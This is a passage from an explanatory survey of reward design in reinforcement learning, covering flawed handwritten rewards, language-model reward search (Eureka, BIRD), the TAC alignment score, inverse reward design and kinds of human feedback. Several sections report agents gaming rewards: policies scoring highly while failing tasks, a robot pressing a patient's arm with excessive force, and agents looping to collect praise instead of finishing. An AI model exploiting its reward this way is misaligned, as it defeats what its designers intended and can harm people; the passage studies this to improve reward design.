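Take the layout where food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the small grid. An agent that keeps drinking gets 0.3 per step. Suppose instead that it walks to the food and is lucky enough to arrive before thirst returns. The walk itself costs nothing compared with drinking, because the agent still gets 0.3 per step. It can then eat for ten steps on average, nine with a reward of 1 and a last one, on which thirst returns, with −0.35. That comes to 8.65. The walk back takes nine steps,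 all hungry and thirsty, for a total of −9:

eating and walking back: 9 × 1 − 0.35 − 9 × 1 = −0.35

drinking for the same 19 steps: 19 × 0.3 = 5.7

Even if the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it ends up about 6 points worse off than if it had stayed. Its chance of avoiding thirst on the way is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and it does even worse on the other trips. An agent that optimises this reward perfectly will therefore never eat.

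The agent stays at the water because of the differences between the four rewards. A step of hunger and thirst earns 1.3 less than a step of drinking, while a step free of both earns only 0.7 more, so a long walk back cancels what the agent gained by eating. Making the reward for drinking negative would not be enough to fix this. Knox notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged when all runs have the same length. Subtracting 0.3 from all four rewards would make drinking worth 0, and the agent would still stay.

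Thinking about accumulated reward did not always prevent the mistake. Participant 23 explained during the session that an agent might prefer to collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. The reward they submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], has this flaw when food and water are in opposite corners, although it works when they are close. The agents in a session trained on randomly chosen layouts, so someone who saw only layouts where the two were close would have had little sign of the problem.

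### The case for tailoring a reward

Singh and colleagues had used the same gridworld, 14 years earlier, to show that a learner can benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Their *optimal reward* for an agent A is what Bratman and colleagues later called the best reward for guidance. If F(h) is the designer's score for the agent's whole history h, including the time it spends learning, and the expectation is over the environments of interest, the optimal reward is

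r\* = argmax over r of E[F(h) | A learns from r]

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards with a Q-learning agent that ran for 75,000 steps without a restart. The plain task metric did very poorly. A reward with one value for being hungry and another for not being hungry did better, but the best reward overall also depended on thirst. It gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. With a large penalty, agents spent so much effort avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

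A tailored reward clearly helped a limited learner, but a slightly different number would have removed the benefit. The experimental setup also matters. Singh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and amount of exploration for each reward, while Booth and colleagues kept those settings fixed and restarted the agent every 200 steps. In the later experiment, the best reward at γ = 0.99 was the same whether or not the agent was thirsty, and the second-best gave the agent slightly more for being thirsty.

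In other experiments, a reward tailored to one environment also worked well in another. Sorg and colleagues, whose forgetful bird did best with a large bonus for novelty, also tested an agent whose internal model could not represent a dark room correctly. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate about 1,400 worms per 100,000 steps. With a reward that also discouraged it from visiting places where its predictions were poor, it ate about 8,950. They then moved the agent to an environment where a large fan made the same model fail in a different way. With the dark-room reward, it ate about 7,800 worms there, compared with 8,060 with a reward tuned for the fan and 3,350 when rewarded only for eating.

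They found something similar with a swinging two-part arm that had to raise its tip above a line. Here they varied the learner by changing how finely it divided up the possible positions and speeds. Roughly the same reward, a small penalty per step plus the height of the tip, was best at every resolution, and it beat the plain objective at all but the coarsest. So a reward can suit a range of learners if it makes up for a weakness they share. There is no such reason to expect a combination of four numbers that happens to work with one learning rate to work with others.

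*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that trying every candidate reward, as Singh and colleagues did, does not scale to larger problems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh developed a method that uses knowledge of how the agent works to adjust the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. Devidze goes further by adapting the reward to the learner's current policy. This reward can change several times during one training run, but the original task reward still measures success.

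This conflicts with the idea that a good reward should work for every learner. If the best reward depends on the learner, low correlations between learners are expected, and a designer who uses one reward for all of them gets worse performance from each.

### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues propose defining the reward twice, once for the task and once as a setting of the learner, which allows this kind of tailoring. Anyone may tune the second reward, as long as the first is used to measure how well the agent has done.

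The difference matters most when researchers compare algorithms. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward on a new algorithm, then removes one of the algorithm's components to test whether it helps, and performance drops. The component may have been useful, or the reward may have suited only the complete algorithm, and the researcher can't tell which from this experiment. With two definitions, the researcher would tune a training reward separately for each version, with the same effort, and score both versions on the task reward.

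This makes comparisons fairer but takes more computing. At 3 to 11 minutes per agent, training ten agents on each of the 107 rewards with the three neural-network algorithms takes about 160 to 590 hours of computing, even in a tiny gridworld. Programs that search for rewards have a related problem because, according to Booth and colleagues, they usually choose a reward first and then tune the network and other settings around it. Searching for the reward and the other settings together may work better, whether the candidate rewards come from a person, a search program or a language model.

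Knox also suggests plotting the return from the task reward and the return from the training reward side by side. If the training return keeps rising while the task return stalls or falls, the agent is getting better at earning the training reward but not at the task. Knox also recommends using two discount factors, one for the task and one that the algorithm can use to make learning stable. In the Hungry Thirsty experiments, training with γ = 0.5 would then not have changed what counts as success.

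Knox and colleagues still consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for cases where designers realise from an agent's behaviour that they misunderstood what they wanted. In those cases, designers should change the task reward to match their new understanding, but not to help the agent learn. At least 13 of the 19 rewards in the driving publications included shaping, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these shaped rewards closely and found no statement for any of them of which part was the task and which part was guidance.

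The task reward, which defines success, was easy to write in Hungry Thirsty because the instructions already contained it. A team working on driving would have to decide how much weight to give a minute of delay, an uncomfortable passenger and a small risk of collision. If its members rated situations one at a time, as most of the 30 experts did, they could make participant 25's mistake in the task reward itself. Every learner would then train towards the wrong task or be judged by it.

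## Helping people write and check rewards by hand

Learning a reward from human feedback takes people's time, so it makes sense to find out first how good a handwritten reward can get. Researchers have tried having a language model write and revise the reward, scoring the reward against an expert's preferences before any agent trains on it, and having the agent treat the reward as evidence about the goal. These methods mostly help with rewards that describe the wrong task, and help less with rewards that suit only one learner.

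### Language models that write the reward

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, automates the usual trial and error. A language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes candidate rewards as short Python programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round from an actual run, in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button:

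1. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and a quick check confirmed that all eight were usable code.
2. PPO, one of the algorithms from the Hungry Thirsty experiments, trained a separate policy on each reward for a million steps.
3. The policy trained on reward A succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the one trained on reward H never succeeded.
4. Eureka kept A and told the language model how A's components, such as reaching for the button and pressing it, had changed over the course of training.
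5. The language model used this feedback to revise A, ready for the next round.

Eureka essentially searches for the optimal reward as Singh and colleagues define it, which depends on the learner. Reward H might have been the best of the eight for another algorithm, but Eureka would still have dropped it.

The same publication, from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 such methods into a common framework, and compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, while CARD trained only four. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and mutates and recombines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other five had no consistent ranking.

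The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- scoring each candidate by the policy from the point in training where its own return peaked
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation

Giving the language model tips on reward engineering did not clearly help, and neither did many of the researchers' own ideas. The researchers then tried 24 variations on an existing method, RDA. Two versions of the resulting method, one that uses the benchmark's own signal and one that doesn't, took the top two places overall. So language models can save people much of the work of writing rewards, and fairly simple versions of the loop do well.

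### One learner chooses the winner

BIRD's experiments do not show whether the winning rewards work with other learners. The researchers used one training algorithm for each group of tasks and did not retrain any reward with a second one. For the group of ten tasks that includes the button press, they chose PPO with default settings because a stronger learner solves several of those tasks "under almost any reasonable reward". That was a sensible way to bring out differences between rewards, but it means some of them would disappear with a better learner.

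A mediocre reward could also win its round through a lucky run, because each candidate trained only one policy. RDA, like the recipe based on it, starts each new policy from the best one found so far, so a reward that wins in the fifth round may be good at improving a policy already trained with earlier rewards. Nobody has checked whether it could train one from scratch.

The search did not seem to be gradually discovering the right description of the task, because its rewards rarely became more like the ones experts wrote for the benchmarks. The researchers measured this with a distance between rewards that ignores potential-based shaping but requires a known reference reward. Over five rounds of four methods on the ten robot-arm tasks, the distance to the reference reward fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Distance also had almost no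 correlation with how well the trained policies did. The rewards were already fairly close to the reference in the first round, which limited how much they could improve. Still, later rounds seem to have made the rewards guide the learner better without making them describe the task more accurately.

One remedy would be to train each candidate with several learners and keep the reward with the best average result. This directly matches the definition of reward overfitting, but it multiplies the compute needed. BIRD's searches on its two humanoid tasks took about 24 GPU-hours each, so using three learners with equal compute needs would take about 70 GPU-hours per search.

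A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour directly, without any reward code, as in *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The prompt contains the task, a few examples or a description of what the user wants, a text version of what the agent did, and a question about whether the behaviour meets the user's wishes. The answer is converted to a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

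In one test, the agent had to accept or reject offers to split a sum of money, and the user wanted it to reject unfair ones. A single example with a short explanation was enough for accurate judgements, but leaving out the explanation lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Nobody selects this reward by training agents on it, so it avoids the dependence on one learner that comes from Eureka's selection. However, a judgement on a finished episode only marks success or failure, which is hard to learn from in long tasks. In the tests with money splits and simple matrix games, each episode was a single step.

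### High scores for bad behaviour

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also includes a small study of whether high-scoring policies did what people wanted. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for the robot arm (0.78), but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26).

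On the humanoid tasks, 9 of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learner was the cause, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. The fault was therefore in the reference reward. Most of the methods had used that same reward to pick their winners on these tasks, so their searches selected for whatever behavior it rewarded.

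In another task, a robot had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see on video, so a person or a language model watching the clip could easily miss this. That much force on a patient's arm is objectionable even if it happens only once, but with only two raters, both authors, the study can't show how common such behaviour is.

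*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that, across 20 dexterous manipulation tasks, about 21% of Eureka's rewards gave no useful learning signal, and both return and success stayed near zero. Another 10% led agents to earn high rewards while failing the task. The paper proposes a competing method, so I would treat these figures as rough. A different learner might make progress on some of the rewards that gave no useful signal, but a more capable learner would probably just exploit the misleading ones sooner.

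### Scoring a reward without training an agent

A designer can also check a reward against an expert's opinions directly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC, for this purpose. An expert looks at pairs of recorded runs and says which is better. The designer computes the return of each run under the candidate reward and checks whether the preferred run has the higher return. TAC summarises the agreement with Kendall's tau-b, the measure that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards:

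TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that only the expert considers equal. Here is an example with five pairs:

| Pair | Return of the preferred run (invented) | Return of the other run (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
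| 1 | 120 | 40 | Agree |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | Agree |
| 3 | 30 | −10 | Agree |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | Disagree |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | Tied under the reward |

So P = 3, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, and TAC is (3 − 1)/√(5 × 4), or about 0.45. If the reward had put pair 5 in the expert's order, TAC would be (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

The score counts all mistakes equally, which can hide a serious one. The earlier driving reward ranks a policy that crashes on one trip in ten above staying parked, though most people would want the opposite. Muslimani and colleagues compare four options: a safe trip, staying parked, the one-in-ten policy and a certain crash. The reward ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so it scores 0.67, even though its one mistake would put a dangerous car on the road.

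Computing TAC involves no training, so a reward can't get a high score by suiting a particular algorithm. Learners can still affect the score through the recorded runs, because if these all come from similar agents, TAC will miss mistakes about behaviour that those agents never showed. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of runs, which they collected from partly trained agents in their experiments. In Hungry Thirsty, TAC scores from 12 such runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200.

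TAC also doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, over an infinite horizon, potential-based shaping leaves TAC unchanged if the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. They present this as an advantage, since shaping doesn't change the task. But a learner can take much longer to learn from one of the two rewards, shaped or unshaped, than from the other, even though TAC gives them the same score.

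### Does the score help designers?

The 2025 paper tested TAC by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw their TAC scores. The better reward was the one that did better on average across three related algorithms with a range of settings, which is a fairer test than using a single learner.

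However, the choices were mostly between a reasonable reward and a badly flawed one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent could collect reward by drinking without eating. Agents trained on those rewards spent fewer than two steps per run not hungry. TAC evidently helps people spot this kind of mistake, but the study provides little evidence about whether it helps them choose between two sound rewards that suit different learners.

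In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a new group of 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the TAC score. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward.

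Rewards from people who saw the score led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for rewards from people who didn't. People who saw the score also reported about 30% less workload. They still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it.

These results come from only 11 participants. Without the score, four of the five participants had a success rate of zero and the fifth had 99%, so the 20% average comes from one person. With the score, three participants had success rates of 99% or more, and the other three had 60%, 17% and zero. The difference is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and one more successful participant in the group without the score would have doubled that group's average.

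A high TAC did not guarantee a good result either. One participant's reward scored 0.68 and never led to a successful landing, while the environment's default reward scored 0.62 and always did. Another participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This reward scored 0.73, but agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. An agent gets no feedback from this reward until it lands safely. The researchers trained all the landers with one algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), so it is unknown how these rewards would rank with another algorithm.

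### Letting an optimiser set the weights

Since people needed so many adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues went on to fit the reward to the expert's preferences automatically. TAC itself is unsuitable for this because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and stays constant otherwise, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow. Their loss function, *Soft-TAC*, replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

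L = 1 − E[y · tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))]

Here y is 1 if the expert preferred run τ₁ and −1 if they preferred τ₂, G is the return under the current reward, and α sets how steep the curve is. As α grows, the expectation approaches TAC if there are no ties.

Soft-TAC differs from the standard cross-entropy loss mainly in how it handles pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. Suppose α is 1 and the run that the expert rejected has a return 5 higher than the other. The slope of the Soft-TAC loss is then about 0.0002, so the pair has almost no influence on the weights. With cross-entropy the slope is about 0.99, so the pair still has a strong influence. Ignoring such pairs helps if the expert misclicked, but if the expert was right, the pair does almost nothing to correct the reward.

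Muslimani and colleagues proved that certain kinds of labelling error do not change the best reward under Soft-TAC. The proof assumes that α goes to infinity and that some available reward fits all the correct answers, but the experiments used α = 1.

In Lunar Lander, agents landed successfully 70% of the time with rewards fitted using Soft-TAC, 50% with rewards fitted using cross-entropy, and 100% with the default reward. The difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy could easily be chance. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, agents trained on rewards fitted with either loss reached returns of about 1,000, compared with about 2,500 for agents trained on the true reward.

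Soft-TAC did clearly better than cross-entropy in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ranked recorded laps by time and used the rankings to fit the reward's weight on progress along the track. Cross-entropy gave a weight of about 0.5 and Soft-TAC about 7. Agents trained on these rewards had average best laps of 278 and 271 seconds, respectively. The Soft-TAC agents were also faster on a second track that was not used to fit the reward. This is evidence that the reward carries over to a new environment, but the learning algorithm was the same on both tracks.

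### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer can only check a reward in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from this limitation. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't assign it a sensible value. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

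Their alternative is for the robot to ask what the engineer could have wanted, given that she wrote this reward for a world without lava. Let w be the weights she wrote, w\* the weights that describe what she really wants, and M the environment she had in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in M that she would truly like:

P(w | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

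Here ξ is the behaviour that an agent would produce in M if it were given w, φ(ξ) records features of that behaviour such as how much grass it crosses, and β says how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

P(w\* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w\*, M) · P(w\*)

There is no lava in M, so a true reward that heavily penalises lava fits what she wrote just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays confident about grass but as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The hard part of the calculation is the constant that the first ∝ sign leaves out. It depends on how every other reward she might have written would have turned out, so the researchers approximate it.

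To plan cautiously, the robot then draws several possible true rewards from the result, scores each square by the lowest of them, and picks the route with the highest total. Suppose each dirt square is worth −1, the target is worth 10, and a lava square is worth −20, −1 and 5 under three sampled rewards. A four-square route with one lava square then scores −3 − 20 + 10 = −13, while an eight-square detour over dirt scores −8 + 10 = 2, so the robot takes the detour. If it had treated lava like dirt, it would have scored the short route at 6 and taken that instead.

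In simulated gridworlds, the method reliably kept the robot out of lava when the robot could tell the terrain types apart. It did worse when a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets labelled each square first, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The method also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

### What the experts' mistakes imply

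The 2023 expert study supports the basic premise of inverse reward design. Many participants submitted rewards that worked in the easier layouts but failed in the hardest one. A robot would interpret such a reward correctly if it treated the reward as evidence about the easier layouts and remained uncertain about the rest.

The study gives less support to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of designer error. They assume that a designer chooses rewards by the behaviour they lead to, with some random error, though they acknowledge that real errors may be systematic. Most of the experts made the same systematic error of rating each situation separately. Inference from participant 25's reward would start with an agent that stands at the water and lead to the conclusion that the participant probably wanted an agent that drinks.

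The inference also needs a model of the agent, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the agent is close to optimal. Suppose a designer tunes a reward on a weak learner that happens to behave well, although the best policy under that reward is bad. If we assumed a near-optimal agent, we would wrongly infer that the designer wanted the bad behaviour. Modelling the learner that the designer actually used would avoid this. So inverse reward design could in principle correct for a reward's dependence on one learner, which neither Eureka nor TAC attempts. I don't know of an experiment that has tried it.

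It would also require better records than researchers usually keep. Of the ten driving publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. Without that information, nobody can reconstruct the setting in which a reward made sense.

Later methods collect more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm combines these into a distribution over the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses which environment to show the designer next. In tests with simulated designers, the most useful environments often looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where two other vehicles were enough to make the car crash. The designer still has to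 respond by revising a formula, though it might be easier to say that the car should not have crashed.

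## Kinds of human feedback and what each asks of the person

People who can't write a formula for good behaviour can still demonstrate it, react to it, choose between examples of it or describe it in words. To compare these kinds of feedback, suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table while someone works nearby on a laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a simulated task like this. The reward is a weighted sum of four features: how upright the cup is, how high the robot carries it above the table, and how far the robot stays from the laptop and from the person. The feedback has to reveal the weights.

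### Demonstrations

The person guides the robot's arm by hand, steers it with a joystick or does the task while the robot watches. An algorithm could simply copy the recorded movements. To learn a reward, it instead looks for weights that make the demonstrated route better than the alternatives, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a common version, in which the person chooses action a in state s with probability

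P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q is the expected return from taking the action and behaving as well as possible afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best action. One demonstration carries a lot of information, because at every step the person chose one action over all the others.

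If the demonstrator keeps the cup level and well clear of the laptop every time, the robot can be fairly sure that both matter. If the cup passes close to the person at the table only sometimes, the demonstrator may not care about that distance, or may have been too busy watching the cup. Merker and colleagues' method is motivated by this problem, since people can't attend to everything at once and demonstrate some features much better than others.

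Demonstrating also takes a lot of effort, because the person has to produce the whole movement. Merker and colleagues recommend comparisons as a low-effort alternative, because the robot generates the options and the person only has to pick one. Some tasks are too hard to demonstrate. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) give the examples of flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and controlling a robot with more moving parts than a simple controller can handle.

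A demonstration shows the robot a route that works, which it might take a long time to find alone. However, the route also reflects the demonstrator's body and skill. Someone who carries a cup in a wide arc around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, or may just need room for their elbow. An algorithm that assumes the person could have taken any route will attribute the whole detour to the laptop. The learned reward then depends on the demonstrator's limitations, and a robot with a slimmer arm will take the same detour unnecessarily.

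One remedy is to tell demonstrators, while they move, whether the robot could do the same. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) compares visual signals, touch signals and both together on two tasks, putting a peg in a hole and tracing a circle. In one comparison, touch signals alone led to the most feasible demonstrations, but the policy trained on them succeeded less often than the policies from the other two conditions. Using both signals gave the highest success rate in both tasks. So a movement that the robot can perform is not necessarily a good one to learn from. These robots copied movements and did not learn a reward, but feasible demonstrations may not be good for learning rewards either. A simpler check is to have the robot replay each recording and see whether it completes the task. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses this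 as one of its measures for comparing hand-guiding, joysticks and gestures.

### Live praise and punishment

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), needs only someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. It repeats these steps:

1. The agent predicts how much praise the trainer would give for each action available to it.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
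3. The trainer watches, and can press one key for praise or another for punishment.
4. TAMER works out which recent actions the trainer was probably reacting to.
5. It compares the trainer's signal with its own prediction and adjusts the prediction model to reduce the difference. If the trainer pressed nothing, it changes nothing, because the trainer may not have been paying attention.

Step 4 matters when actions come quickly. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, which is faster than people can react. TAMER assumes the trainer was reacting to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. Suppose a key press comes exactly at the end of an action. That action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The one before it covers 0.1 seconds of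 the 0.4-second range and gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

When the trainer punishes an action, the agent predicts less praise for that action. Once it predicts more praise for another action, it tries that one instead, so it doesn't need to explore at random.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, and 19 used it to train agents in Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group couldn't program. The instructions on Knox and Stone's *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) allow about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real Tetris session. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. A conventional learner used for comparison cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. TAMER therefore produced a decent player quickly, though the best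 programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games.

With the coffee robot, the trainer might praise a steady movement and punish one that brings the cup near the laptop. The robot learns which movements the trainer likes, including ones the trainer could not have demonstrated, but not whether a movement earned praise for being level, being slow or heading the right way. The trainer also has to watch the whole time, and can only react to what this particular robot does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the same action can get praise or punishment depending on how the learner behaved earlier.

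### Why praise makes a poor reward

A TAMER agent cares only about the praise for its next action, which amounts to a discount factor of γ = 0. An obvious extension would be to treat predicted praise as an ordinary reward and let a more far-sighted learner maximise its sum. But suppose the trainer gives 1 for every step towards the right spot, nothing for a step away from it and 5 for putting the cup down there. One step from the end, the robot can finish and collect 5. It can also step back, forward, back and so on, which earns praise on every second step:

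γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.7 this comes to about 1.4, so the robot delivers the coffee. At γ = 0.99 it comes to about 50, and with no discounting it grows without limit. In both cases the robot never finishes. The same fault kept the bicycle from arriving, though here it comes from a well-meaning trainer's praise rather than a designer's formula.

People do tend to give the kind of feedback that causes this. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that 45 of 46 earlier TAMER trainers had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise even though their agents couldn't clear 10 lines per game.

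Knox and Stone then took the 19 reward models that people had produced in Mountain Car by training agents at γ = 0, and used each to train new agents with other discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted praise per run as their driving got worse. The reward models had worked for the agents people trained but did not transfer to more far-sighted ones.

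The trainers might have given different feedback if they had been training a far-sighted agent from the start. Knox and Stone tested this in a maze of 30 squares, where 42 people each trained an agent with one of five discount factors (γ). Agents still did worse at higher γ. At the end, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop that an agent could repeat to earn praise indefinitely. Trainers were adapting their feedback to the learner. Most of those who trained agents at γ = 0.99 or 1 had switched to giving more punishment than praise, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked.

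The experiments support giving little weight to future praise in tasks that end at a goal. They don't show that people judge only the moment, and TAMER assumes that trainers think ahead. If someone praises a step because it will get the coffee delivered, the praise already takes the delivery into account, and adding up praise over many steps counts the same delivery repeatedly. Praise of this kind is closer to the value or advantage of an action than to a reward.

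The problem largely disappeared when Knox and Stone changed the maze so that an agent reaching the goal went straight back to the start. The task no longer ended, and the agent could keep earning praise, so it had no reason to avoid the goal. Agents with γ = 0.99 now did at least as well as short-sighted ones, and they learned more about the goal. Of the 19 that were successfully trained with γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the best route, and 9 found a way round when the researchers blocked that route. No agent with γ below 0.9 found the detour. People's praise therefore contained information about where the agent should end up, and a far-sighted learner could use it.

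This success also depended on the learner. The agents had recalculated the value of every square in the maze many times per step, which is impossible in large tasks. Knox and Stone also tried a learner that mostly updated squares near its current position, as many standard algorithms do. It took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the original. Praise probably raised the values of familiar squares above those of distant ones, which kept their initial value of zero.

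### Comparisons

For the coffee robot, a labeler might compare a segment showing a fast route past the laptop with one showing a slow route around it. The algorithm then searches for a reward that scores the preferred segment higher.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. Labelers also need no skill at controlling the robot, and because they can watch recordings at their own pace, nobody has to guess which action they meant. Someone who would praise both segments still has to choose between them, but a reward learned this way can still be positive at every step, so in tasks that end, the agent may still loop to collect reward, as it can with praise. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that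 comparisons first became established in robotics and similar tasks. Researchers then used them to train models that summarise text, and InstructGPT made the same recipe standard for language models: collect human rankings of answers, fit a reward model and train against it.

Each comparison is easy to answer but gives the algorithm little information. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. Covering every pair of settings would have needed 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 in 30 minutes before the researchers stopped them to prevent exhaustion. A questionnaire took the same people just over 4 minutes. This version of the comparison method was unusually demanding because it included every pair instead of selecting the most useful questions.

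A comparison also doesn't show why the labeler made the choice. A labeler who prefers the slow route may do so because of the laptop, the speed or the level cup. Oprea and Bâra describe the same problem with language models, where a labeler may weigh helpfulness, accuracy, safety and politeness but reports only which answer they preferred. They trained ten language models to predict such choices in a public dataset. The models' ROC-AUC, a measure of how well they separated preferred answers from rejected ones, stayed below 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the models four extra measurements (length, toxicity, whether the answer was a refusal, and how closely it matched the question) raised the best result to 0.84. The models had evidently missed patterns in the choices when given only the text, but the improvement doesn't show that these patterns were the labelers' reasons.

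Labelers may also care about something the benchmark's reward leaves out. In the user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each segment's true return above the video. For some pairs, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. A researcher who checks labels against the return would count these preferences as mistakes, but they may be the feedback the designer needs.

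People compare only the segments they are shown, so their feedback depends on the learner that produced those segments. If the robot in the videos never tilts the cup, nobody will say that tilting is bad, and a different learner may try it.

### Rankings, ratings and corrections

A labeler can also rank several segments instead of choosing between two. Ranking four routes for the coffee gives six pairwise comparisons, but the labeler has to keep all four routes in mind. A ranking also doesn't show how good the routes are overall, so the best of four bad routes gets the same rank as the best of four good ones.

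A rating gives each route an absolute score, say from 1 to 10, and the algorithm fits a reward whose total over the route is close to that score. The scores show how much better one route is than another, provided the labeler uses the scale consistently. Someone who has only seen spilled coffee may give an 8 to the first cup that arrives half full, then a 4 to an identical delivery a week later. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. The same score would then mean different things early and late in training, and a reward model fitted to both would partly reflect the learner's progress.

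With a correction, the person takes something the robot did and improves it. Suppose the robot passes 20 centimetres from the laptop, and the person pushes the arm out to 50 centimetres, which makes the route 10 centimetres longer. If the reward simply adds up clearance and path length, we can infer that

30 × (value of 1 cm of clearance) ≥ 10 × (cost of 1 cm of path)

So the person values a centimetre of extra clearance at least a third as much as a centimetre off the path's length. We don't know whether 50 centimetres was enough, or whether the person was also trying to avoid a cable. Corrections take some of the effort that demonstrations do, and they depend heavily on the learner, because people correct the mistakes that the particular robot makes.

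An emergency stop is the simplest kind of feedback related to corrections. The algorithm infers that staying still would have been better than carrying on. Stopping the robot takes the person almost no effort, but it doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

### Written instructions

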